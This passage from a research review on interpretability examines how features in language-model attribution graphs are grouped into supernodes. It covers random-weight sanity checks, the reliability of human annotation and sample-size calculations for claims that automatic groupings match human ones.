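| An arithmetic mechanism | 12 | 0.6% |
| Anything else | 103 | 5.5% |

The groups can score high even though their names are unhelpful, because the judge doesn't have to work out whether a group helps explain the model's answer. Features that respond to the digit 4 do belong together, and a judge who reads "digit 4" can find them.

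Inaccurate feature descriptions aren't the main cause either. Given a single feature's description, the judge found 81% of the texts that activate it, compared with 85.4% on the demonstration graphs. The problem is probably that the texts don't always show what a feature does. A feature that helps to add 6 and 9 may be most active on dates or prices, and a description of those texts can be accurate without mentioning addition.

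The text detection score may be a sign of a problem. It is 0.40 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 for the program's full run on the demonstration graphs. But texts full of numbers may be hard to tell apart, and Patel and colleagues report no random groupings for the arithmetic graphs, so it's hard to know how good 70% is.

The program may also have had little chance of finding both paths. In the two graphs that Patel and colleagues show, the model produces only the first digit of the answer ("5" for 114 + 405 and "1" for 60 + 90). The exact sum of the last digits hardly matters for that digit unless it causes a carry. Gemma-2-2B may also add differently from Haiku. But it still has to combine the leading digits somehow, and fewer than 1% of the group names refer to any such step.

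### Sanity checks for saliency maps

Researchers who study image classifiers had met this problem before. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the classifier has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back to the input, and checked whether the maps changed. They also compared maps from a normal network with those from one that had memorised randomly shuffled labels.

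Maps from two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, changed substantially in both tests. Maps from a third, Guided Backpropagation, stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses neither a model nor training data. A map can look convincing because it traces the outline of a bird, which an edge detector would also do without having learned what a bird is.

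With a method called integrated gradients, the bird stayed visible in the map after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the original map. Anyone judging by eye could have missed that the map no longer reflected the trained network.

Supernodes based only on a shared token resemble the edge detector's outlines, because anyone could draw them from the prompt alone.

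### Features from untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-weights test to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on three kinds of untrained or randomised model:

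- a model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of the trained weights;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens) left in place;
- the model as it was before any training.

The control replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise in the trained model, so that the model's activity no longer depended on the text. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and judged from each description whether the marked tokens in a text activated that feature.

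The control scored near chance. The randomised models scored far closer to the trained model than to the control, especially at the larger sizes. The gap between randomised and trained models was wider at the smallest sizes, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that description scores separated trained from random one-layer models.

An untrained model can have readable features because text is structured before the model processes it. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve much of this structure, or perhaps add to it. If each token has its own vector, a feature can respond only to "Dallas" even though the model has learned nothing about Dallas.

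They checked how closely features were tied to single tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token $t$, the entropy of its activity is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature active on only one word has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on four words has an entropy of 2. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if features become more abstract. In randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not show this rise. The autoencoders therefore found different features in trained and randomised models, but the description scores largely did not reflect this difference.

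This makes the arithmetic result look worse, because nearly two-thirds of those group names refer to surface tokens, and an autoencoder can find features for such tokens even in an untrained model. A "Texas" group on the Dallas prompt is better evidence of learning, because the word "Texas" isn't in the prompt.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active. Its decoder holds the direction that each feature adds when the autoencoder rebuilds the model's activity. The researchers trained three restricted versions:

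- The **Frozen Decoder** has fixed random directions and a trained encoder.
- The **Frozen Encoder** has fixed random activation patterns and a trained decoder.
- The **Soft-Frozen Decoder** has a trained encoder, and its directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

They compared these with a fully trained autoencoder on several tests. For interpretability, they used a detection test with 100 texts, half of which activated the feature. For probing, they used a simple classifier to detect a concept, such as a person's profession, from the single most relevant feature. For editing, they transferred feature values from one word to another to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while still giving French as the language spoken there.

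The abstract reports that the baselines nearly matched the trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly beat them on editing (0.73 against 0.72). The full results for one type of autoencoder, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, are more mixed:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
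| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing score in the abstract comes from the Frozen Decoder baseline, and the editing score comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder baseline. No single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on both. Across all layers, models and versions in the appendix, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, though often by a small margin.

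#### How random the baselines are

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is less random than it sounds. If $w_0$ is a feature's random starting direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it, training can reach

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,u$$

This vector has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $u$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a feature can align substantially with something the model has learned and still count as near-random. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the restricted directions have almost no chance of coming within 0.8 of an arbitrary true feature, but a partial match may be enough to do well on these tests. This objection weakens their result but doesn't overturn it, because editing fell only to 0.681 and probing to 0.637 when the limit was tightened to 0.95, which leaves a possible similarity of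 about 0.31.

The encoder matters most for interpretability, because the judge's only information is which texts activate a feature. The Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.88 on this test, but its encoder was fully trained. Only the Frozen Encoder has random activation patterns, and just about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Guessing would score 0.5. The paper is good evidence that a dictionary can score well when its directions are heavily restricted, but not that random features are generally as interpretable as learned ones.

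The editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, so that is the baseline for comparison. On Llama-3-8B, one Frozen Decoder that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, while trained autoencoders scored only about 0.53. The near-ties on that model are weak evidence about random features because even the trained autoencoders hardly edited anything. On Gemma's layer 12, where editing worked, the Frozen Encoder's gain over 0.5 was about 64% of the trained autoencoder's gain, and the Frozen Decoder's was about 25%.

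#### Whether the gaps are larger than the noise

A published reply to Korznikov and colleagues is hard to find, but Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) helps in judging whether the gaps between their scores are real. Chanin ran standard tests five times on one autoencoder, also trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The spread in results suggests that two single-run scores must differ by at least 0.016 on interpretability, or 0.035 on single-feature probing, for the difference to be reliable. By this standard, the interpretability gap (0.90 against 0.87) is small but real, while the probing gap (0.72 against 0.69) could be noise. These thresholds are only a rough guide because they come from a different autoencoder and leave out variation between training runs.

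Chanin also found that most of the tests struggle to separate similar autoencoders, so a tie may reflect a weak test as much as a weak autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues similarly present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. Their experiment on artificial data with known features supports this, since three of four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

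Readable features aren't necessarily good for steering, either. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and ranked them by interpretability and by how well their features steered the model. The rank correlation was 0.298, so, ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two autoencoders steered better in about 65% of pairs. When they selected the features that most changed the model's next-token probabilities, the correlation disappeared.

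None of these experiments used transcoders, the dictionaries used to build most of the attribution graphs discussed here. Korznikov and colleagues say their method would work on transcoders but don't claim that the gaps would be the same.

### Separating good features from good sorting

Random groupings of real features, like those that Patel and colleagues scored, test whether the sorting matters. They can't show whether the features themselves reflect anything the model has learned. That requires random features as well, which gives four combinations:

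| | Features sorted by the program | Features sorted at random |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned features** | The grouping under test | How much of the score remains without sensible sorting |
| **Random features** | How much of the score remains without learned features | What the describer and judge can achieve with neither |

Patel et al. filled the top row. Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. tested random features individually rather than in groups, so the bottom row still seems empty for supernodes.

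The most useful result would be how much the program's sorting raises the score over random sorting, both for learned features and for random features. Suppose learned features score 80% when the program sorts them and 22% when sorted at random, and random features score 70% and 20%. The program's sorting adds 58 points for learned features and 50 for random features. Only 8 points of the improvement would depend on having learned features, and the rest would reflect the program's ability to sort whatever descriptions it received. If the program's groups of random features scored only 30%, its sorting would add 10 points for random features, and 48 of the 58 points would depend on having learned features.

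For the bottom row, a partly frozen transcoder on the trained model would be better than an untrained model, because the trained model would still answer "Austin". An untrained model's graph for the Dallas prompt would trace the causes of some arbitrary token. The partly frozen transcoder would probably reproduce less of the computation, so researchers should report how much of each graph consists of error terms and give the program equal numbers of features in both rows.

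### Finding the intermediate state or country

The strongest evidence that Patel and colleagues' program finds more than surface tokens comes from their 100 prompts about capitals. The intermediate step is a US state in half of the prompts and a country in the other half, such as Canada in a question about Toronto. The program produced a group for that state or country on 97 prompts. Patel and colleagues examined the other three by hand and found that the program had left the relevant features ungrouped on two, and that the pruned graph for the third had no such features.

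They counted a success when a group's name matched the intermediate concept, and removed false matches by hand. This is a better measure of explanation than a detection score, because the answer is known in advance and usually doesn't appear in the prompt. But it only works when researchers already know which step to look for, and it doesn't measure the quality of the rest of the grouping.

Patel and colleagues also steered these groups. Switching a group off made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activity made the answer more likely, even on prompts that the model had originally answered wrongly. The increase is more convincing than the decrease, because the entity swaps showed that changing random features can also displace a correct answer, but there is no obvious reason why a random change would make "Austin" more likely. Patel and colleagues report no matched random sets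 for this experiment, so we can't tell how much of either effect is specific to the groups.

### What the grouping model already knows

GPT-5 mini surely learned in training facts such as that Dallas is in Texas, so it could have named many of the intermediate states without using any features. With "Dallas" in the prompt and "Austin" among the likely next tokens, it might label a loose set of features about American places "Texas", even though its instructions require names to come from the feature descriptions.

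Some results count against this explanation. On the Burlington prompt, GPT-5 mini named Vermont when it grouped transcoder features but not when it grouped MLP neurons. If it were relying only on its own knowledge, it should have named Vermont both times. It can presumably also carry a digit, yet it almost never named an addition step. But Burlington is a single example, and an intermediate state such as Vermont is much more obvious to look for than a step in a sum.

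A direct test would be to give GPT-5 mini the Dallas prompt and its likely next tokens, but with feature descriptions from the Oakland graph. If it named a "California" group, or no state at all, it would be following the descriptions, whereas if it named a "Texas" group, it would be using prior knowledge. The test would need pairs of graphs in which the borrowed descriptions don't mention the original state. Patel and colleagues don't report such a control, although it would take little effort to run. If none of 100 swapped runs named the prompt's own state, the true rate would probably be below 3%.

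Swapping wouldn't catch any bias that the prompt introduces into the descriptions. The instructions for describing features favour a specific place over a broad category, so GPT-5 mini might describe a feature for several Southern states as "Texas" on the Dallas prompt. To check for this, researchers could have it describe the same features again without the prompt and count how many of the "Texas" features it still labels "Texas".

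Other programs would need different controls. ADAG forms its clusters without a language model, so outside knowledge can affect only their names. In Birardi and Paulo's program, a language model uses outside knowledge to write "Texas" into the probe prompts, but a feature gets that name only if it is most active on that word. Running the Dallas features on probes about Oakland would show how many of them also get the name "California".

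## How far human annotation can serve as the standard

Comparing a program's grouping with a person's makes sense only if the person's grouping is worth matching. The 15 annotated graphs in Patel and colleagues' work come from a software demonstration, although they call them "reference graphs", which suggests a set of correct answers.

### Where the human groupings come from

*Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the page for the *circuit-tracer* package, describes the demonstration notebook as "pre-annotated" graphs with interventions, so its groups also serve as steering targets. Someone preparing such a notebook needs only a few clear groups to illustrate a circuit and doesn't have to sort the whole graph.

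Patel and colleagues credit the annotations to Michael Hanna, Mateusz Piotrowski, Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. According to Anthropic, Hanna and Piotrowski developed the library, with mentorship from Ameisen and Lindsey, who were lead authors on the original circuit-tracing papers. Patel and colleagues don't report who annotated each graph, how many people worked on it, or whether two people ever grouped the same graph independently. The human scores could therefore reflect one expert's habits, and we can't tell how much they would change with another annotator.

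The annotators probably knew what to look for. Anyone who has read about the two-step reasoning from Dallas to Austin will search a similar graph for the intermediate step. GPT-5 mini's knowledge of geography raises the same concern, so prior knowledge could affect both the human and the automatic groupings.

The other human groupings have similar origins. Arora and colleagues call their eight hand-selected supernodes "gold", but took them from an earlier paper by the same four researchers. Probe prompting also began with hand annotation. Birardi printed out activations and annotated them for several days before he thought of using related prompts. Annotators who had no part in building the program would provide a better standard.

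Anthropic also released graphs that it had not yet analysed. If these graphs still have no published annotations, two people could independently group the features in each one without an existing answer to imitate.

### Why agreement between annotators matters

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which people who independently do the same task give the same answers. It limits how closely a program can match any one annotator.

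Suppose annotators decide whether each feature belongs in the "Texas" group. Each makes the decision that careful experts would eventually settle on 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

A program that agrees with one annotator on 82% of features matches that annotator as often as a second person would. A program that always matched the experts' decisions would agree with either annotator 90% of the time. To reach 95% agreement with one of them, a program would have to reproduce some of that annotator's mistakes.

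Using more annotators raises this limit. A majority vote of three such annotators would be right 97% of the time, so a perfect program could agree with it on 97% of features. This calculation assumes that disagreements are mistakes. If one annotator sorts by subject and another by role, both groupings may be sensible, and a majority vote could produce an incoherent mix of the two. It would then be better to keep both groupings and compare the program with each.

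No published study seems to have measured how well two people agree when they group the same attribution graph. Recent work on text annotation shows why that figure matters when judging an automatic method. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), the best language model's agreement with human annotators was 0.794, which is 0.206 below perfect agreement but only 0.078 below the agreement between people (0.872).

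The comparison also depends on who the human annotators are. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) studied evaluative language, such as praise and criticism, in TED talks. Language models agreed with a senior researcher on the categories of evaluation more than linguists in training did. Someone who compared the models only with the trainees might conclude that models annotate better than people, even though both groups reached moderate agreement at best. Both groups also did poorly on the same two categories, which suggests that those categories are hard to apply.

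With at least three annotators per graph, researchers could leave out one person at a time and check whether the program agrees with the others as well as that person does. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical procedure to justify replacing human annotators with language models.

### Human judgements of clusters in BERT

The closest measured case involves clusters of words. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) studied BERT, an early language model from Google. They took about 210,000 words from news articles and recorded the model's activity for each word in its sentence. A clustering algorithm then grouped the words into 1,000 clusters based on how similar their activity was in the final layer.

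Three annotators examined 279 of these clusters, along with the sentences the words came from. They decided whether each cluster was meaningful and named those that were. After a further step to resolve disagreements, 243 clusters (87%) counted as meaningful.

Dalvi and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as the rescaled detection scores. When annotators judged whether a cluster was meaningful, observed agreement was 0.917 and kappa was 0.61, which implies chance agreement of about 0.79. Chance agreement is high because people who say "yes" to nearly nine clusters in ten will often agree even if they answer at random.

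An agreement score of 0.61 counts as "substantial" by a common rule of thumb. But this score measures each annotator's agreement with the final label, which the annotators' own answers helped determine. Agreement between two annotators could be much lower.

We can estimate how much lower if we assume that every answer was "yes" or "no" and that the final label matched the annotators' answer whenever all three agreed. Each annotator differed from the final label on about 8.3% of clusters. If the final label always followed the majority, every split had one dissenter, so the annotators split on about 25% of clusters. Any two of them would then agree on about 83% of clusters, giving a kappa of about 0.2. If the final label always followed the minority instead, any two would agree on about 92%, giving a kappa of about 0.6. The true kappa probably lies between these values.

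The BERT annotators only had to judge clusters that an algorithm had already formed. Grouping features by hand is harder and gives people more ways to disagree.

The annotators also judged whether a cluster could merge with its nearest neighbour to form a larger meaningful group. For example, clusters of American and British rock bands could merge into a cluster of rock bands. They approved 142 of 187 mergers (76%), so for most of these clusters both a narrow and a broader grouping made sense. The same may be true in an attribution graph.

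#### When the program's label may be better

In *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) had ChatGPT label clusters of this kind and concluded that its labels were accurate and semantically richer than the human ones.

If this is right, scoring ChatGPT by its agreement with the human labels would penalise it for being more informative. The same kind of scoring could penalise a program that splits an annotator's "places" group into Texas and its neighbours, which is another reason to have independent raters judge the disagreements.

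### What automatic scores miss

Even if no single grouping is correct, human annotation can reveal when an automatic score has stopped measuring what people care about. This happened with topic models, which find lists of related words in documents.

After Chang and colleagues introduced the intruding-word test, researchers largely replaced it with automatic scores. The most common score is higher when a topic's words appear near each other more often than by chance. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 papers on neural topic models. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier methods, but none had tested the claim systematically with people.

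Hoyle and colleagues compared two neural models with an older one on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. One neural model clearly had the best automatic score. In the human evaluations, that model did better on the intruding-word test, but the older model did better when people rated the topics directly. In a resampling experiment, about a fifth of the differences that were significant on even the best automatic scores had no matching difference in the human scores.

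Some of the disagreement came from the human annotators. They said they knew the words in over 90% of cases for two of the models, but in only 70% for the winning neural model. When the researchers removed answers from people who didn't know the words, that model's human scores rose substantially. Other topics used familiar words but made sense only to someone who knew the documents. In a topic from property listings, which included "bedroom", "taxes" and "broker", 23% of people found the intruder.

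Raters of supernodes could have the same trouble. A group of features that respond to the openings of obituaries might look incoherent to someone who sees only a few words from each text. Researchers should ask raters whether they understand the material and show them enough context to judge it.

Hoyle and colleagues also calculated that they needed at least 15 raters per topic for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of a given size. The eight in Chang and colleagues' study were too few by this standard. Each human grouping of an attribution graph may reflect just one person's judgement.

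### Labels and true groups

Even perfect agreement between annotators wouldn't make their grouping the true one. *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (Peel, Larremore and Clauset, 2016) makes this argument about algorithms that group a network's nodes using only its links. Researchers often test these algorithms by checking whether they recover known labels, such as employees' departments in a company. An attribution graph is also a network, so much of the argument applies to supernodes.

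A standard test case is a karate club with 34 members that split into two factions after a dispute. Researchers usually treat the factions as the correct answer. But one widely used statistical model fits the club's friendships better when it divides the members into leaders and followers than by faction. If the model is adjusted for how many friends each member has, its groups are closer to the factions.

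The variant would score better in a test against the factions. If the original study had recorded who the club's officers were, and researchers had used that as the answer instead, the first model might have scored higher, even though the friendships would be the same.

One member had more friends on the president's side but joined the instructor's faction. He was two weeks from his black-belt exam and would have had to start again as a novice under the president. Most algorithms put him in the president's group, which counts as an error because he joined the other faction, even though it correctly reflects his friendships.

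Peel and colleagues give four possible reasons why an algorithm's groups might not match the labels. All of them could apply to supernodes:

| Reason for the mismatch | Example with supernodes |
|---|---|
| The labels are unrelated to the network's structure | The annotator groups features with similar descriptions that do unrelated things |
| The labels and the algorithm capture different aspects | The annotator sorts by subject and the program by role |
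| The network has no clear groups | The features shade into one another |
| The algorithm performs poorly | The program puts unrelated features together |

A low agreement score supports the last explanation only if researchers have reason to reject the other three. Mismatches are common. *Community detection in networks* (2014) compared the output of several popular algorithms with known labels on real networks and found that none matched well.

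In a similar example from the BERT study, Dalvi and colleagues found that only 30% of the 1,000 clusters consisted almost entirely of one part of speech, such as singular nouns. By a part-of-speech standard, the other 70% would have been failures, yet people found 87% of the sampled clusters meaningful.

Peel and colleagues also prove that a network alone can't determine its true groups, because processes with different groups can produce the same links. They prove a "no free lunch" theorem as well, which states that all algorithms have the same average accuracy, measured by adjusted mutual information, over all possible networks and true groups.

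#### Limits of the argument

Under the second theorem, grouping programs are equally good only on average over every possible problem, and most of those problems look nothing like a real attribution graph. Peel and colleagues point out that one program can still be better than others on a particular kind of network.

Human supernodes are also more informative than the labels in many of these networks, because an annotator forms them by examining the features and their connections, whereas a person's department exists independently of their friendships. A human grouping is therefore better treated as a competing analysis of the same graph. We have good reason to take it seriously, particularly if steering confirms it, but it can still be wrong or incomplete.

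Peel and colleagues agree that labels are useful, and they propose a permutation test for whether labels are related to a network's links. The test checks whether the real labels allow a more compact description of the links than shuffled labels do.

They tried this on friendships in a law firm, with five attributes of the lawyers as labels. Four of the five passed at the 5% level. Several groupings can therefore be relevant to the same network, and passing the test doesn't make any of them the true one.

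Researchers could run the same test on human supernodes, shuffling the annotator's labels within each layer. They would need to adapt the method to edges that have a direction and a strength. They could also test the program's grouping this way, without treating either grouping as the correct answer.

### What "as good as human" requires

Patel and colleagues conclude that their program's supernodes are "as interpretable as" those made by people. Their evidence on text detection is that the two kinds scored almost the same. But a small study can easily miss a large difference, so failing to find one doesn't show that there is none.

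#### Graphs and repeated runs

Repeated runs on the same graph add no new prompts, so they can remove only part of the uncertainty. If the true difference between the program and the annotator varies across graphs with standard deviation $\sigma_g$, and each run adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_s^2 / m}{n}}$$

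where $n$ is the number of graphs and $m$ the number of runs per graph. Suppose $\sigma_g$ is 15 points and $\sigma_s$ is 10. With 15 graphs, the standard error is 4.7 points for one run per graph, 4.0 for five and 3.9 for an unlimited number. A researcher who treated five runs on each of 15 graphs as 75 independent results would get 2.1, about half the correct value.

Even with no noise from the runs, the 95% margin of error for 15 graphs would be

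$$2.14 \times \frac{15}{\sqrt{15}} \approx 8.3 \text{ points}$$

The multiplier is 2.14 instead of the usual 1.96 because the sample is small. A tie would be compatible with the program being about 8 points better or worse. This assumes a spread of 15 points, since Patel and colleagues don't report scores for each graph. If near-duplicate prompts give almost the same difference, the 15 graphs count as only about nine independent ones, and the margin grows to about 11.5 points.

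#### Showing that a difference is small

An equivalence test checks whether any difference between the program and the annotator is too small to matter, whereas the usual test checks whether there is a difference at all. Researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and then test whether the data rule out a larger advantage for either one. At the 5% level, this means that the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely within the margin.

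A test on 15 graphs could never pass with a margin of 5 points. Its 90% interval would extend 6.8 points on either side of the average difference, so it would exceed the margin even if that difference were zero. The test would need at least 27 graphs for the interval to fit within the margin.

Researchers also want a good chance of passing if the two really are equal. For an 80% chance, the approximate number of graphs is

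$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \, \sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{8.57 \times 15^2}{5^2} \approx 77$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the differences and $\delta$ the margin. The value 1.645 comes from the 5% level, and 1.282 allows a 10% chance of failing on each side. The answer depends strongly on these choices:

| Spread of differences | Margin | True difference | Graphs needed, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
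| 15 points | 5 points | 0 | 77 |
| 10 points | 5 points | 0 | 34 |
| 15 points | 10 points | 0 | 19 |
| 15 points | 5 points | 2 points | 155 |

The formula slightly understates the number for small samples. Researchers should also choose the margin before they see the results, because with a wide enough margin almost any two groupings would count as equivalent.

Researchers who only want to show that the program is not much worse than a person can use a one-sided test, which needs about 56 graphs under the assumptions of the first row. This would be a sensible goal for a program whose main advantage is cost. On feature detection, the program leads by so much that sample size matters less than whether the test is biased in the program's favour.

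Annotating 77 graphs would take one person 77 to 154 hours, at one to two hours per graph, and the result would still apply only to that annotator. A claim about people in general requires several annotators, and some of them should group the same graphs so that researchers can separate differences between people from differences between prompts.

### Models with known circuits

Researchers can avoid relying on annotators by building a model whose circuit they already know. Tracr, a compiler from DeepMind, translates a short program into the weights of a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so the location of every step in the network is known. InterpBench instead contains small transformers trained so that chosen parts carry out chosen steps, which makes their weights more like those of an ordinary model.

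Models built to run a known program could provide true groups for a test. Suppose the program counts how often the letter "a" appears and then checks whether the count is even. Features that represent the count should form one group, and those that represent whether it is even should form another. If a grouping method mixes them, we know it has made a mistake.

But these models lack much of what makes real graphs hard to group. A compiled model represents each step cleanly, so it has little of the duplication that led researchers to use supernodes. The tasks are small and involve almost no knowledge of the world. A method that reads example texts, like Patel and colleagues', would get little information from a model that processes only strings of letters. The known circuit also specifies parts of the network or variables in the program, so researchers who train a dictionary on the model still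 have to decide which of its features correspond to each variable.

Artificial data can test other stages of the process. Neuronpedia lists SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with about 16,000 synthetic features for checking whether sparse autoencoders recover features known in advance. In *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, Singh et al. (2023) tested a method for describing parts of a language model, first on artificial modules with known explanations, which it often recovered, and then on BERT, where no correct explanations were available. Starting with artificial cases is sensible because failure on an easy case with a known answer clearly signals a problem. Success is weaker evidence because artificial cases may not resemble real ones.

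Researchers can also create a known answer in a real graph by listing one feature twice, with different example texts for each copy. Any sensible grouping should put both copies in the same supernode or leave both out. Researchers could run this test on both annotators and programs using the Dallas graph itself, with its duplication and ambiguity intact. The test would show how consistently each treats the same feature, but not whether "Texas" and "Dallas" should be separate groups.
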